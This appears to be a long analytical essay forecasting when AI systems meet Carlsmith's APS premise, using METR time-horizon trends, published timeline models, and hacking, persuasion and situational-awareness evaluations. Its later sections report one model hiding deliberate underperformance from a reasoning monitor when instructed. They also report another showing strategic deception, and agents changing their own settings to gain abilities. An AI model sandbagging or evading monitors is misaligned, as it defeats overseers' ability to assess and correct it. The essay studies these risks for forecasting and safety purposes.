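Sarma and colleagues suggest that the assumptions behind long timelines would need revision once AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks, roughly a work-month, without help. Malo and colleagues use the work-month and the work-year as milestones in a study of whether companies will build software instead of buying it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts with Eli Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project, also uses a threshold of one work-year. Their main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he thinks this milestone requires from three work-years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That change alone removes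 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the rate he expects.

Sixteen work-years is simply four doublings beyond one work-year. It represents the view that even year-long tasks would not be enough. In a later update, AI Futures Project said it was unclear which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does.

None of these targets follows from the capability premise, because Carlsmith's definition doesn't include task lengths. An Automated Coder might satisfy the weak version of the premise, if coding is most of the work in engineering, but could fall short of the middle version. The targets could also be too high. A persuasive conversation may take less than an hour, so a system could outperform the best humans at persuasion, which is on Carlsmith's list, without being able to finish a month-long software project. Choosing a target therefore requires a judgement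 about the premise that can't be derived from horizon data.

### Three doubling times from one series

METR's January 2026 release of Time Horizon 1.1 contains three doubling times for the 50% horizon. They differ because each estimate starts with models from a different year.

| Models released since | Time Horizon 1.1 | Original tasks | Growth per year on Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
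| 2023 | 131 days (107 to 161) | 165 days (129 to 211) | 7 times |
| 2024 | 89 days | 109 days | 17 times |

The first row combines old and new horizons because METR did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the new tasks and used their old horizons instead. METR published no interval for the 2024 window, which has the fewest models.

Changing the tasks also shortened the two more recent doubling times by about a fifth. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, so the new series may follow a slightly different trend. METR considers the new suite an improvement overall.

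Later fits agree most closely with the middle row. METR's results file now covers models released up to April 2026, and Poleg, who charts it, fits doubling times of about 188 days overall and 129 days since 2023. Malo and colleagues also get 129 days since 2023, with an interval of 102 to 154. In the AI Futures update, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Their reasons included the faster trend on METR's new tasks and the fact that newer models had stayed on that trend. All these estimates use METR's data, so their agreement is not evidence that METR's tasks are representative.

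A few new models can easily change a doubling time estimated over a short window. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, August 2025) put the horizon's doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Five months later, METR estimated 109 days for the two years combined on the original tasks, which is shorter than either of the earlier figures.

The fastest growth rate also includes models from early 2024 whose horizons were still between 2 and 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises with task length in that range, so some of that growth may not repeat on longer tasks.

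Errors in the estimates of how long people take to do the tasks seem to affect the doubling time less than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through METR's whole calculation. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that stretches every task by the same proportion changes the horizons but not the doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR's harder tasks went to stronger human testers, which could change the doubling time. The analysis is also a blog post from 29 November 2026 with code written almost entirely by AI, so it deserves less weight than METR's own intervals, which are much wider than 10%.

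### A grid of nine dates

The table below combines the three targets with the three doubling times. It counts from 1 March 2026, between Anthropic's internal deployment of Mythos Preview in February and its release in April. Each cell gives the number of days until the horizon reaches the target and the month in which it does.

| Target | 89-day doubling | 131-day doubling | 196-day doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
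| Work-month | 301 (Dec 2026) | 443 (May 2027) | 663 (Dec 2027) |
| Work-year | 620 (Nov 2027) | 913 (Aug 2028) | 1,365 (Nov 2029) |
| 16 work-years | 976 (Nov 2028) | 1,437 (Feb 2030) | 2,149 (Jan 2032) |

Suppose, for illustration, that the forecaster gives a 25% chance that the trend stalls before reaching the target and otherwise considers all nine cells equally likely. Each cell then has a probability of 75% ÷ 9, or 8.3%. The trend reaches the target by the end of 2027 in four cells, by the end of 2028 in six and by the end of 2030 in eight.

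| Target | By end of 2027 | By end of 2028 | By end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work-month | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Work-year | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| 16 work-years | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| All three, equally weighted | 33% | 50% | 67% |

The probability for the end of 2027 ranges from 0% to 75% depending on the target, so a forecaster who reports only the 33% hides the choice that affects the result most. The weights on the doubling times matter much less. Giving the middle rate half the weight and the others a quarter each changes the bottom row only to 31%, 50% and 69%.

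The 33% is also sensitive to small changes in the inputs. In one of its four cells, the work-month at the slowest rate, the forecast reaches the target on 24 December 2027, a week before the cutoff. Counting from Mythos Preview's release on 7 April instead of from 1 March moves that date into 2028 and lowers the figure to 25%. Starting from a horizon of 15.5 hours instead of 16 has the same effect. The figure drops by eight points because there are only nine cells. Spreading the probability over many targets and doubling times would give a smoother answer, but not one based on better evidence.

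Starting from the 80% horizon makes a larger difference. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon is 3 hours 6 minutes, so a target that requires 80% success is 2.4 doublings further away than it would be from the 50% horizon. That adds 211 days at the fastest rate and 464 at the slowest, if the two horizons grow equally quickly, and METR says their trends are very similar. The bottom row becomes 8%, 25% and 58%. Kokotajlo's one-year target requires 80% success, so the 80% horizon is the appropriate starting point for it.

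The 25% chance of a stall lowers every probability in the grid by a quarter. If that chance were 10%, the bottom row would be 40%, 60% and 80%, and if it were 50%, the row would be 22%, 33% and 44%. Using the same chance for every cell is crude, because a trend has more time to stall before reaching a distant target. With a 10% chance of stalling each year, the trend would have a 92% chance of continuing through the shortest wait in the grid and a 54% chance of continuing through the longest, and the bottom row would be 38%, 55% and 70%. A stalled trend may also resume, so none of these figures is the probability that the capability never arrives.

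### Growth that speeds up or slows down

Every cell assumes that each doubling takes as long as the last. In its original study, METR tested this assumption by fitting exponential, linear and hyperbolic curves to models released between early 2019 and March 2025. The exponential fit much better than the other two. METR rejects a logistic curve, which grows exponentially at first and then levels off, because it has seen no sign of levelling. But it notes that the early part of a logistic curve looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data can imply very different ceilings. The good exponential fit is therefore only weak evidence against a ceiling.

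It is also weaker evidence against acceleration, since the comparison ended in March 2025. As the window has moved forward, the doubling time has shortened from 196 days to 131 to 89. Steadily accelerating growth would produce this pattern, but a single change of pace around 2024 would produce much the same one. METR's January 2026 release had only 11 models that were the best available when they came out, too few to tell the two explanations apart.

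Whether doubling times shrink, stay constant or grow hardly matters for the nearest target. In the next table, the first doubling takes 131 days in every column, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the same time, or 10% more, depending on the column. If r is the ratio of each doubling time to the previous one, n doublings take 131 × (1 − rⁿ) ÷ (1 − r) days, or 131n days if r = 1.

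| Target | Each doubling 10% shorter | Steady | Each doubling 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work-month | March 2027 | May 2027 | July 2027 |
| Work-year | January 2028 | August 2028 | July 2029 |
| 16 work-years | August 2028 | February 2030 | October 2032 |

The date for a one-work-month horizon moves by about two months either way, whereas the dates for 16 work-years are more than four years apart. In the first column, even infinitely many doublings take a total of 1,310 days, so the horizon becomes infinite in October 2029. An infinite horizon could mean that an AI's success relative to people's doesn't fall as projects get longer, which is possible if the AI can do every step at least as well as they can, and notices and repairs its own mistakes.

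The AI Futures Project's model has a parameter for how quickly doublings of the time horizon get easier or harder. According to Thomas Kwa in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing that parameter alone could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa suspects that time horizon is too poorly defined to settle the parameter's value. The AI Futures Project concedes that people disagree strongly about the parameter, which can lead to vastly different predictions.

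Some recent evidence points towards acceleration. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and published its findings on 5 November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's index of benchmark results had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. The case for acceleration depends on models that Anthropic has not released. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that the pace had barely changed apart from a jump at Mythos.

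If horizon growth sped up in proportion, a doubling time of 89 days would fall to 47. But the index measures benchmark scores, not horizons, and the two may not rise together. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's caveats. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look faster. METR saw no major bottleneck for the next 12 months, but said it had no confidence in that conclusion. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement. The finding therefore justifies putting some weight on shorter doubling times, but it is weak evidence for any particular length.

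Budget limits could slow horizon growth. Developers have recently multiplied their spending on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, but they cannot keep doing so once it takes up a large share of a training budget. Total computing power faces a similar limit, and Kwa models its growth as slowing from 2.6 times a year to 2 times around 2030 and then gradually to 1.25. If horizons kept doubling every 89 days, they would reach a work-year in November 2027 and 16 work-years in November 2028. If the doubling time rose to 196 days after the end of 2026, those dates would move to November 2028 and January 2031.

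It is unclear how much reinforcement learning has contributed to horizon growth. Greenblatt had thought that greatly scaling it up might produce an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. Developers did scale it up, but progress was only somewhat faster than before, with no very large jumps. Kwa notes that developers have already found several things to scale up in turn, including initial training, reinforcement learning and the computing power a model uses while answering. Finding one or two more could keep the trend going.

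### Published models

The AI Futures Project's forecasts show that estimates from a detailed model can shift by years within a few months. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model did, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before then. By April 2026 the forecasts had moved earlier again, with Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder going from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

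The group has since added two other ways of dating the milestone. One uses AI company revenue, and the other, which it prefers, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. The simplest version applies the horizon conversion to uplift minus one. Kokotajlo's medians are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) = 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

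The target is easier to defend than a horizon, but the starting point is harder to measure. An earlier METR study of developers found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought too low, while the average answer in an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's employees was 4. The wait would be 33 months starting from 1.2 and 13 months starting from 4.

All three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident as a result. The agreement is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be, because the same people chose the inputs for each method and say they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs, but Lifland saw the output of the simple uplift model before setting his uplift parameters.

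Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, got figures from the model that can be compared with the grid: a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought these were overconfident and lowered them to 60% and 80%. All the group's forecasts now assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so anyone using them for the capability premise has to allow separately for pauses and regulation that would delay when an APS system becomes possible.

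Kwa built his model as a simpler alternative, with 8 parameters instead of 33 and no time horizons. It tracks the share of AI research and development that AI can automate. If AI has automated a share f and humans remain the bottleneck on the rest, research labour becomes 1 ÷ (1 − f) times as productive, so automating half of the work doubles productivity. The share rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) grows.

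Kwa assumes that in January 2026 software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold a year. Raising the automated share from 50% to 73% takes between a 4.5-fold and a 67-fold increase in effective compute. On an S-shaped curve of this type, going from 40% to 99% takes about five such steps. If each step needs a 16-fold increase, each takes 1.1 years, and the share reaches 99% in mid-2031. At the ends of Kwa's range, the date would be late 2028 or early 2034. This rough calculation leaves out the extra speed that automation brings and the later slowdown in the growth of computing power. The full model includes both and has a median in 2032.

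Kwa thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. Kwa's model doesn't give the probability of a stall or deliberate slowdown, so a forecaster has to estimate it separately. The model took about 15 hours to build and write up, and its inputs are educated guesses. Kwa wanted to test it against data from before 2026, but doubts that this is feasible because AI had automated very little research before 2025.

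Malo and colleagues make the simplest projection. They fit a straight line to the logarithm of METR's horizons and extend it, excluding any model with a 50% horizon above 16 hours.

| Horizon reached | Trend since 2023 | Trend since 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Work-week (40 hours), 50% success | December 2026 | November 2027 |
| Work-month, 50% success | September 2027 (April 2027 to February 2028) | November 2028 |
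| Work-month, 80% success | September 2028 | August 2030 |
| Work-year, 80% success | January 2030 | August 2032 |

Their September 2027 date for the work-month is four months later than the matching cell in the grid, even though the doubling times are almost the same. The grid starts from Mythos Preview's own reading, while their trend line reaches 16 hours only in about July 2026. A forecaster should start from the line if they think Mythos Preview was ahead of a steady trend, and from Mythos Preview's reading if they think the trend itself has shifted. Moving the grid's starting date to 1 July lowers the figure for the end of 2027 from 33% to 17%.

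Malo and colleagues also tested whether an earlier trend would have predicted later results, by fitting a line to the leading models of 2023 and 2024 and comparing it with the eight leading models that followed. All eight had longer horizons than the line predicted, and the median ratio of actual to predicted horizon was 3.6, or nearly two doublings. This is the best available check on the method, but a modest one, because the eight models are successive products of a few companies using similar techniques. Their results are therefore closer to one independent observation than to eight. Malo and colleagues call their dates an extrapolation rather than a forecast.

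Informal checks suggest that progress so far has been faster than the older trends but slower than the most aggressive scenario. In Planned Obsolescence's *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, a METR researcher reports that forecasts made on 14 January 2026 for the whole year already seemed much too conservative the following month. The AI Futures Project estimates that events have moved only 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, its scenario of very rapid progress. These checks favour using a spread of doubling times rather than a single one, but as Sarma and colleagues point out, the field has few resolved forecasts for checking anyone's calibration.

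### What the percentages refer to

The 50% figure for the end of 2028 is the probability that some model's 50% horizon on tasks like METR's will have reached the forecaster's chosen target by then. It is not yet a probability for the capability premise, or even for the advanced-capability condition.

The qualifier "on tasks like METR's" matters a great deal. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt expects 50% horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026 on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. AI would then reach the work-year target on those tasks about a year earlier than in the fastest column of the grid. Yet he gives slightly less than a 30% chance that AI will fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028. In his view, most of the uncertainty about automation would remain even after AI reached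 a work-year horizon on the most favourable tasks.

Horizons on real work may also grow at a different rate from horizons on tests. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal research tasks grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Four months at one company is a short record, and the mix of tasks that researchers hand to agents may have changed over that time. But if Naam is right, adding a fixed number of doublings for the difference between tests and real work would correct too little. With the two extra doublings from the earlier example, the grid gives 8%, 25% and 67%. Naam's argument implies lower probabilities, especially for 2030, when the gap would have had the longest time to widen.

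## Judging whether existing systems already meet the capability and planning conditions

As of late 2026, it is no longer safe to assume, as the forecasts so far do, that nobody can build an APS system yet. AI systems can find and exploit previously unknown security flaws on their own, and in text conversations they change people's minds more effectively than champion debaters do. The forecaster first has to compare existing systems with the definition and estimate the probability that one of them fits, because if one does, there is no arrival date left to forecast.

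To meet the capability condition, a system must outperform the best humans at a task and come close to fully automating that same task. Most tests provide better evidence about one of these requirements than the other.

### Hacking

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI agents can carry out complete attacks on simulated company networks, called ranges. The attack on one range takes 32 steps. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed this range in 6 of 10 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The same version of Mythos Preview completed a second range, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 runs. AISI also has a set of shorter cyber tasks. Six of them would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

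These networks were easier targets than most real ones. The agents started with access to the network, and the ranges AISI uses have no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI says the results do not show how well models would do against defended systems.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) classifies the company's September 2026 model as "Critical" in cybersecurity, one level above "High". A model reaches this level if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from only a general goal. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel and produced working attacks on both. Experts supervised for safety but gave it no ideas. Astra took 29 hours on the browser attack,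 against a version that lacked some protections, and another 12 hours to adapt it to the official release.

The security company Irregular also tested Astra and got less dramatic results. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It solved none in the hardest category and had no success against fully hardened targets, which is hard to reconcile with a "Critical" label that depends on hardened targets. OpenAI and Irregular may have chosen different targets or meant different things by "hardened", but OpenAI is withholding the details needed to settle this because some systems may still be vulnerable. Astra was also about the same as Sol at evasion, which matters a great deal to a real attacker, succeeding on only 52% of Irregular's evasion tasks compared with Sol's 51%.

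None of these tests had the best human hackers attack the same targets. Astra found previously unreported flaws in software that many people examine, which is the closest thing to a comparison. But human experts also find new flaws in browsers, and one of them might have found these in the same 41 hours. The hacking results are therefore better evidence that AI can automate the work than that it outperforms the best humans.

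### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) directly compares AI with very good human persuaders. Participants had a text conversation with either an AI or a human, assigned at random, who tried to change their view on a British policy question. They rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The 56 human debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

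| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

Forty-three of the debaters returned for about eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place. They still trailed the AI by 4.1 points. In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

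The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It replied in under a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. This does not count against the capability condition, because Carlsmith asks only whether a system outperforms humans, at any speed.

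Other limits matter more. The participants were paid to take part and were talking to strangers, and experienced negotiators, salespeople or politicians might do better than debaters. The effects also faded. At a follow-up, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The AI's effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

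AI has outperformed elite humans at a task it carried out from start to finish, but the task was a single conversation of about 14 minutes. A political campaign also has to reach people, earn their trust and keep their support. Whether the conversation alone "grants significant power" depends on how many people would have one like it outside a paid study.

### Research

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. If the model has solved problems that defeated mathematicians for decades, it has clearly outperformed them at something. The model is relevant even though OpenAI hasn't released it, because the premise is about what people can build.

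Mathematicians have not confirmed most of the results. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* adds that OpenAI revised 14 more. Those 17 are about 2% of the 722 manuscripts, but these errors came to light early, so the final share could be much higher. OpenAI also released versions of many proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each logical step. Lean would catch a sign error, but mathematicians still have to judge whether the assumptions are right and whether the result matters.

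OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, and the manuscripts cover 372 groups of related results. If each group answers one problem, the model produced something OpenAI thought worth publishing for about 9% of the problems. That would be a remarkable rate on problems that experts had failed to solve. But the model didn't choose the problems, and OpenAI decided which results were worth publishing. Choosing good questions and recognising important answers are a large part of research, so this is stronger evidence that the model can outperform experts than that it can automate research.

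Most of the evidence suggests that existing systems cannot fully automate AI research. METR had no reliable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, but concluded that it would not enable fully automated AI research and development. Astra is more capable, but OpenAI places it below the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. It solved 78% of 41 debugging problems from OpenAI's own research that had taken experienced researchers hours or days. It also beat Sol at speeding up the training of a small language model, though OpenAI says this does not show that it could design and run training at full scale. The two rejected papers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues also suggest that agents can do the engineering in a research project without being able to run the project well.

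In biology, a system can be much better at answering questions than at doing research. Astra answered 56% of virology troubleshooting questions correctly, while human experts averaged 22%. Yet it fell short of OpenAI's provisional thresholds on all four tests that asked it to predict laboratory results. Three of those tests used unpublished data.

A low score doesn't prove that a model lacks a capability. OpenAI treats its test results as a lower bound because better tools or longer runs might reveal more capability. Astra is also good at hiding deliberate underperformance. When testers told it to do badly on a test of hazardous knowledge and avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught less than 11% of the answers Astra got wrong on purpose. This is a reason to be a little more cautious about low scores, but it isn't evidence that Astra faked any of them, because Astra was following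 instructions in that experiment.

The other two tasks on Carlsmith's list add little to the case. In engineering, maintainers have rejected AI patches that passed the tests, which is evidence against near-full automation, though only for models from 2025 or earlier. For strategy in business, war or politics, it is hard to say what a fair test would be.

### Agentic planning

The planning condition is much easier to meet than the capability condition. Carlsmith counts MuZero, a program that learns a model of a game such as chess and uses it to plan its moves, as an agentic planner. A system can qualify even if it plans only a single action. It can also qualify if it has no objective until somebody gives it a task, so mostly waiting for instructions doesn't disqualify today's agents.

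However, acting over a long period does not prove that a system plans. AlphaStar, which plays the computer game StarCraft, carries out long and complex strategies, but Carlsmith left open whether it acts on anything like a representation of the long-term consequences of what it does. An AI agent that works for 29 hours might likewise be choosing one plausible next step after another.

The details of what agents do make it less likely that they are only following learned habits. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra could not exploit the flaw that the testers had assigned, so it recalled a different one and used that to reach the goal. In one of Irregular's tests, it tried an attack on its own data before using it on the target. An observer could have predicted both actions, at least roughly, by assuming that the system had a goal and a model of what its actions would do, which is the standard Carlsmith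 sets. Learned habits might explain some of this behaviour, but they explain it less well when the agent exploits flaws that nobody had described before.

Mythos Preview's time horizon is far longer than the condition requires, whether it is 10 hours or 50, so disputes about the exact figure hardly matter here. It also doesn't matter much that agents sometimes plan badly, because the agents that gave up on their best research ideas too early were still making plans and carrying them out.

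A forecaster could reasonably assign a probability of at least 95% to the claim that some existing system plans agentically. The same system must also meet the capability condition, which is a harder requirement. In the hacking tests, the same runs are evidence of both capability and planning, since an agent can hardly complete a 32-step attack without something like a plan. The persuasion results are less clear evidence of planning, because the researchers chose the AI's strategy and a typical conversation had only six turns. An AI could persuade someone in such a short conversation by giving a good reply each time, without planning ahead.

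### Two verdicts on the same results

The case that existing systems already qualify is strongest for the weak version of the premise, which requires a system to do most of the work in one listed task at the level of a typical experienced professional. The canvassers were experienced professionals who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations, and the AI clearly beat them. In hacking, Astra itself found flaws in a browser and a kernel and wrote its own attacks, which is a large part of what professional security researchers do. One task is enough, so AI's failings in research don't matter here. We also shouldn't require a system to do everything a human professional does before we call it powerful. Someone with thousands of copies of Astra would be formidable at attacking computers even if people had to pick the targets.

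However, people did part of the job before each of these tests began. They chose the target, supplied the audience or posed the problem, and decided what counted as success. The tests also left out much of what makes the work hard, such as defenders who fight back or an audience that would rather do something else. The middle version requires near-full automation at or above the level of the best humans, and no result shows both for a whole occupation. Earlier tests also give reason for caution, since agents have repeatedly done worse at real work than their scores suggested.

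Much of this disagreement is about how broadly to define a task. If "persuasion" means changing a stranger's mind in a text conversation, AI already outperforms the best humans anyone has tested, but we don't know whether it does if persuasion means winning an election. Carlsmith's definition helps a little, because a task counts only if doing it at an advanced level grants significant power. Hacking meets that condition more clearly than persuasion does, since a single working attack on a widely used browser could give access to many computers, while a single conversation moves one person's opinion by a few points.

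Suppose a forecaster considers the middle version's capability and planning requirements task by task, and gives a 30% chance that an existing system meets them for hacking, 25% for persuasion and 10% for research. If these are independent, the chance that the requirements are met for at least one task is 1 − (0.7 × 0.75 × 0.9), or 53%. If they can be met for persuasion or research only when they are also met for hacking, the chance is 30%. The right figure should lie between the two, because the same doubt about what counts as automation affects all three estimates. 40% would be reasonable, and the same forecaster might give 75% for the weak version and almost zero for the strong one.

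### How "already true" changes a dated probability

Let q be the probability that the premise is already true, and let F₀(T) be the probability that it becomes true by the end of year T if it isn't true yet. The dated probability is then:

F(T) = q + (1 − q) × F₀(T)

The next table uses the earlier illustrative forecast with a ten-year median and an 85% eventual probability as F₀.

| Chance that the premise is already true | By end of 2026 | By end of 2030 | By end of 2040 | By end of 2070 |
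|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 13% | 55% | 81% |
| 10% | 10% | 22% | 59% | 83% |
| 40% | 40% | 48% | 73% | 88% |
| 80% | 80% | 83% | 91% | 96% |

A 40% chance that the premise is already true raises the probability for every deadline to at least 40%, adding 35 points for 2030 but only 8 for 2070. It also raises the probability that the premise is ever true from 85% to 91%, because the premise can't remain false forever in the 40% of cases where it is already true. Shortening the median wait would leave that probability at 85%.

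F₀ should perhaps be later than the original forecast, because if Astra does not qualify despite everything it can do, whatever is missing may be harder to achieve than the forecaster thought. With a median of 20 years instead of ten, the 40% row becomes 42%, 58% and 81% for the three later deadlines.

The value of q also has to cover all four conditions: the same system must have the capability, plan agentically, be strategically aware and be affordable. If there were a 40% chance that an existing system met the first two, and a 75% chance that it met the other two given the first two, q would be 30%, not 40%, and the figure for 2030 would be 39%.

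Part of the uncertainty in q is about facts, such as whether Astra could beat a well-defended network, and better tests could reduce it. The rest is about what the words mean, which no test will settle. Someone who is sure that the weak version is true and the middle version is false should give those two answers separately, because averaging them into "50% already true" would describe neither version.

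A 40% chance that an existing system already qualifies has a modest effect on the total in Carlsmith's 2070 argument. If we treat his 65% as the forecast for the case where nothing qualifies yet, that chance raises it to 79%, and the product of the six premises rises from 5.1% to 6.2%. This calculation keeps the later credences fixed, but they should change too. If Astra counts as an APS system, Carlsmith's 40% for premise 5, permanent disempowerment, has to apply to a world in which the first APS systems are about as capable as Astra. That is a reason to lower it, although that world would also have less time to prepare for stronger systems.

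## Setting a probability for strategic awareness from situational-awareness tests

A system that plans and outperforms the best humans at hacking is an APS system only if it is also strategically aware, meaning that it plans using a reasonably accurate model of the effects of gaining power. Evaluators mostly test situational awareness, which is a system's knowledge of itself and its circumstances. Their results are evidence about strategic awareness only if a system without strategic awareness would do worse on the tests.

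### Questions about what a model is

TakeoverBench's *Situational Awareness*, a web page that tracks scores on such tests, identifies two of them as directly relevant to safety: a set of challenges by Google DeepMind and the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD). SAD has more than 12,000 questions in seven categories. They test whether a model can recognise text it has written, predict its own behaviour, tell an evaluation from real use and follow instructions that depend on knowing what it is. In an invented example, a question might show the model a request to count the vowels in a list of words and ask whether the request came from a customer or from a researcher's test.

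The full dataset is expensive to run, so TakeoverBench uses a smaller version, SAD-mini.

| Model | Released | SAD-mini score |
|---|---|---|
| davinci-002 | November 2022 | 41% |
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | 61% |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 67% |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | July 2025 | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 85% |

The list has no models from 2026, but the best score had already risen by 18 points in the 20 months after Claude 3 Opus came out. The lowest score matters just as much to a forecaster. It was 41%, from davinci-002, a descendant of GPT-3, so guessing probably accounts for a good part of any score. If we set the pass mark at 60%, GPT-4 would have passed in 2023, when it mostly answered questions in a chat window and few people would have called it strategically aware.

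The scores don't simply follow general ability either. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, scored 56%, below the much older GPT-4. The difference may come from how much each developer taught its model about itself, such as its name, its maker and its usual working conditions. A developer can teach a model these facts without teaching it anything about power.

### Challenges that require an agent to use what it knows

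Google DeepMind's eleven challenges are more demanding because the agent has to act. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives "Max Tokens" as an example. The agent's settings tightly limit how much text it can produce at a time, and its task requires more. It can succeed only by noticing the limit and changing its settings. Many of the other challenges also require the agent to realise that it could give itself an ability it lacks.

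Gemini 3 Pro solved three of the eleven challenges. Overall it did about as well as the Gemini 2.5 models, scoring higher on some challenges and lower on others. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79% on SAD-mini, so a model can answer most questions about itself correctly and still be poor at using that knowledge to complete a task.

A count such as "three of eleven" also depends on how many attempts the evaluators allow and how many successes they require. Google DeepMind ran each challenge 50 times. A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50, so the success rate on each challenge is more useful than the number of challenges solved.

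The count soon went out of date. In February 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reported that the model succeeded almost 100% of the time on three challenges, including Max Tokens, that no earlier model had solved consistently. Its results on the other challenges were inconsistent, and it stayed below the alert threshold, the level at which the company looks more closely at a possible danger. By August, *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reported that the smaller Flash model was stronger than Gemini 3.1 Pro on situational awareness. Neither publication gives a new total out of eleven.

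Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) reports no material increase in the relevant abilities since 3.7 Flash and relies on that model's results, so a forecaster should count the two models as one test.

Even with a total for every model, eleven tasks would be too few to measure gradual progress well. Solving one more task raises the score by about nine percentage points, and a model could improve a great deal without solving another. TakeoverBench chose SAD partly for this reason.

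### The inability argument

Google DeepMind uses the challenges in an *inability argument*, which holds that a model cannot cause a certain harm because it lacks an ability the harm requires. The harm here is severe damage by a model that covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The company expects such a model to do the damage mainly by sabotaging code, research or decisions. It argues that the model would need at least basic situational awareness and the stealth of a top human to do this. Separate tests cover stealth, the ability to get round basic oversight.

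The assessment of Gemini 3 Pro used this argument. Outside testers found that the model had a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. The company's experts thought this was very unlikely to cause severe real-world harm because the model was not capable enough at stealth and situational awareness.

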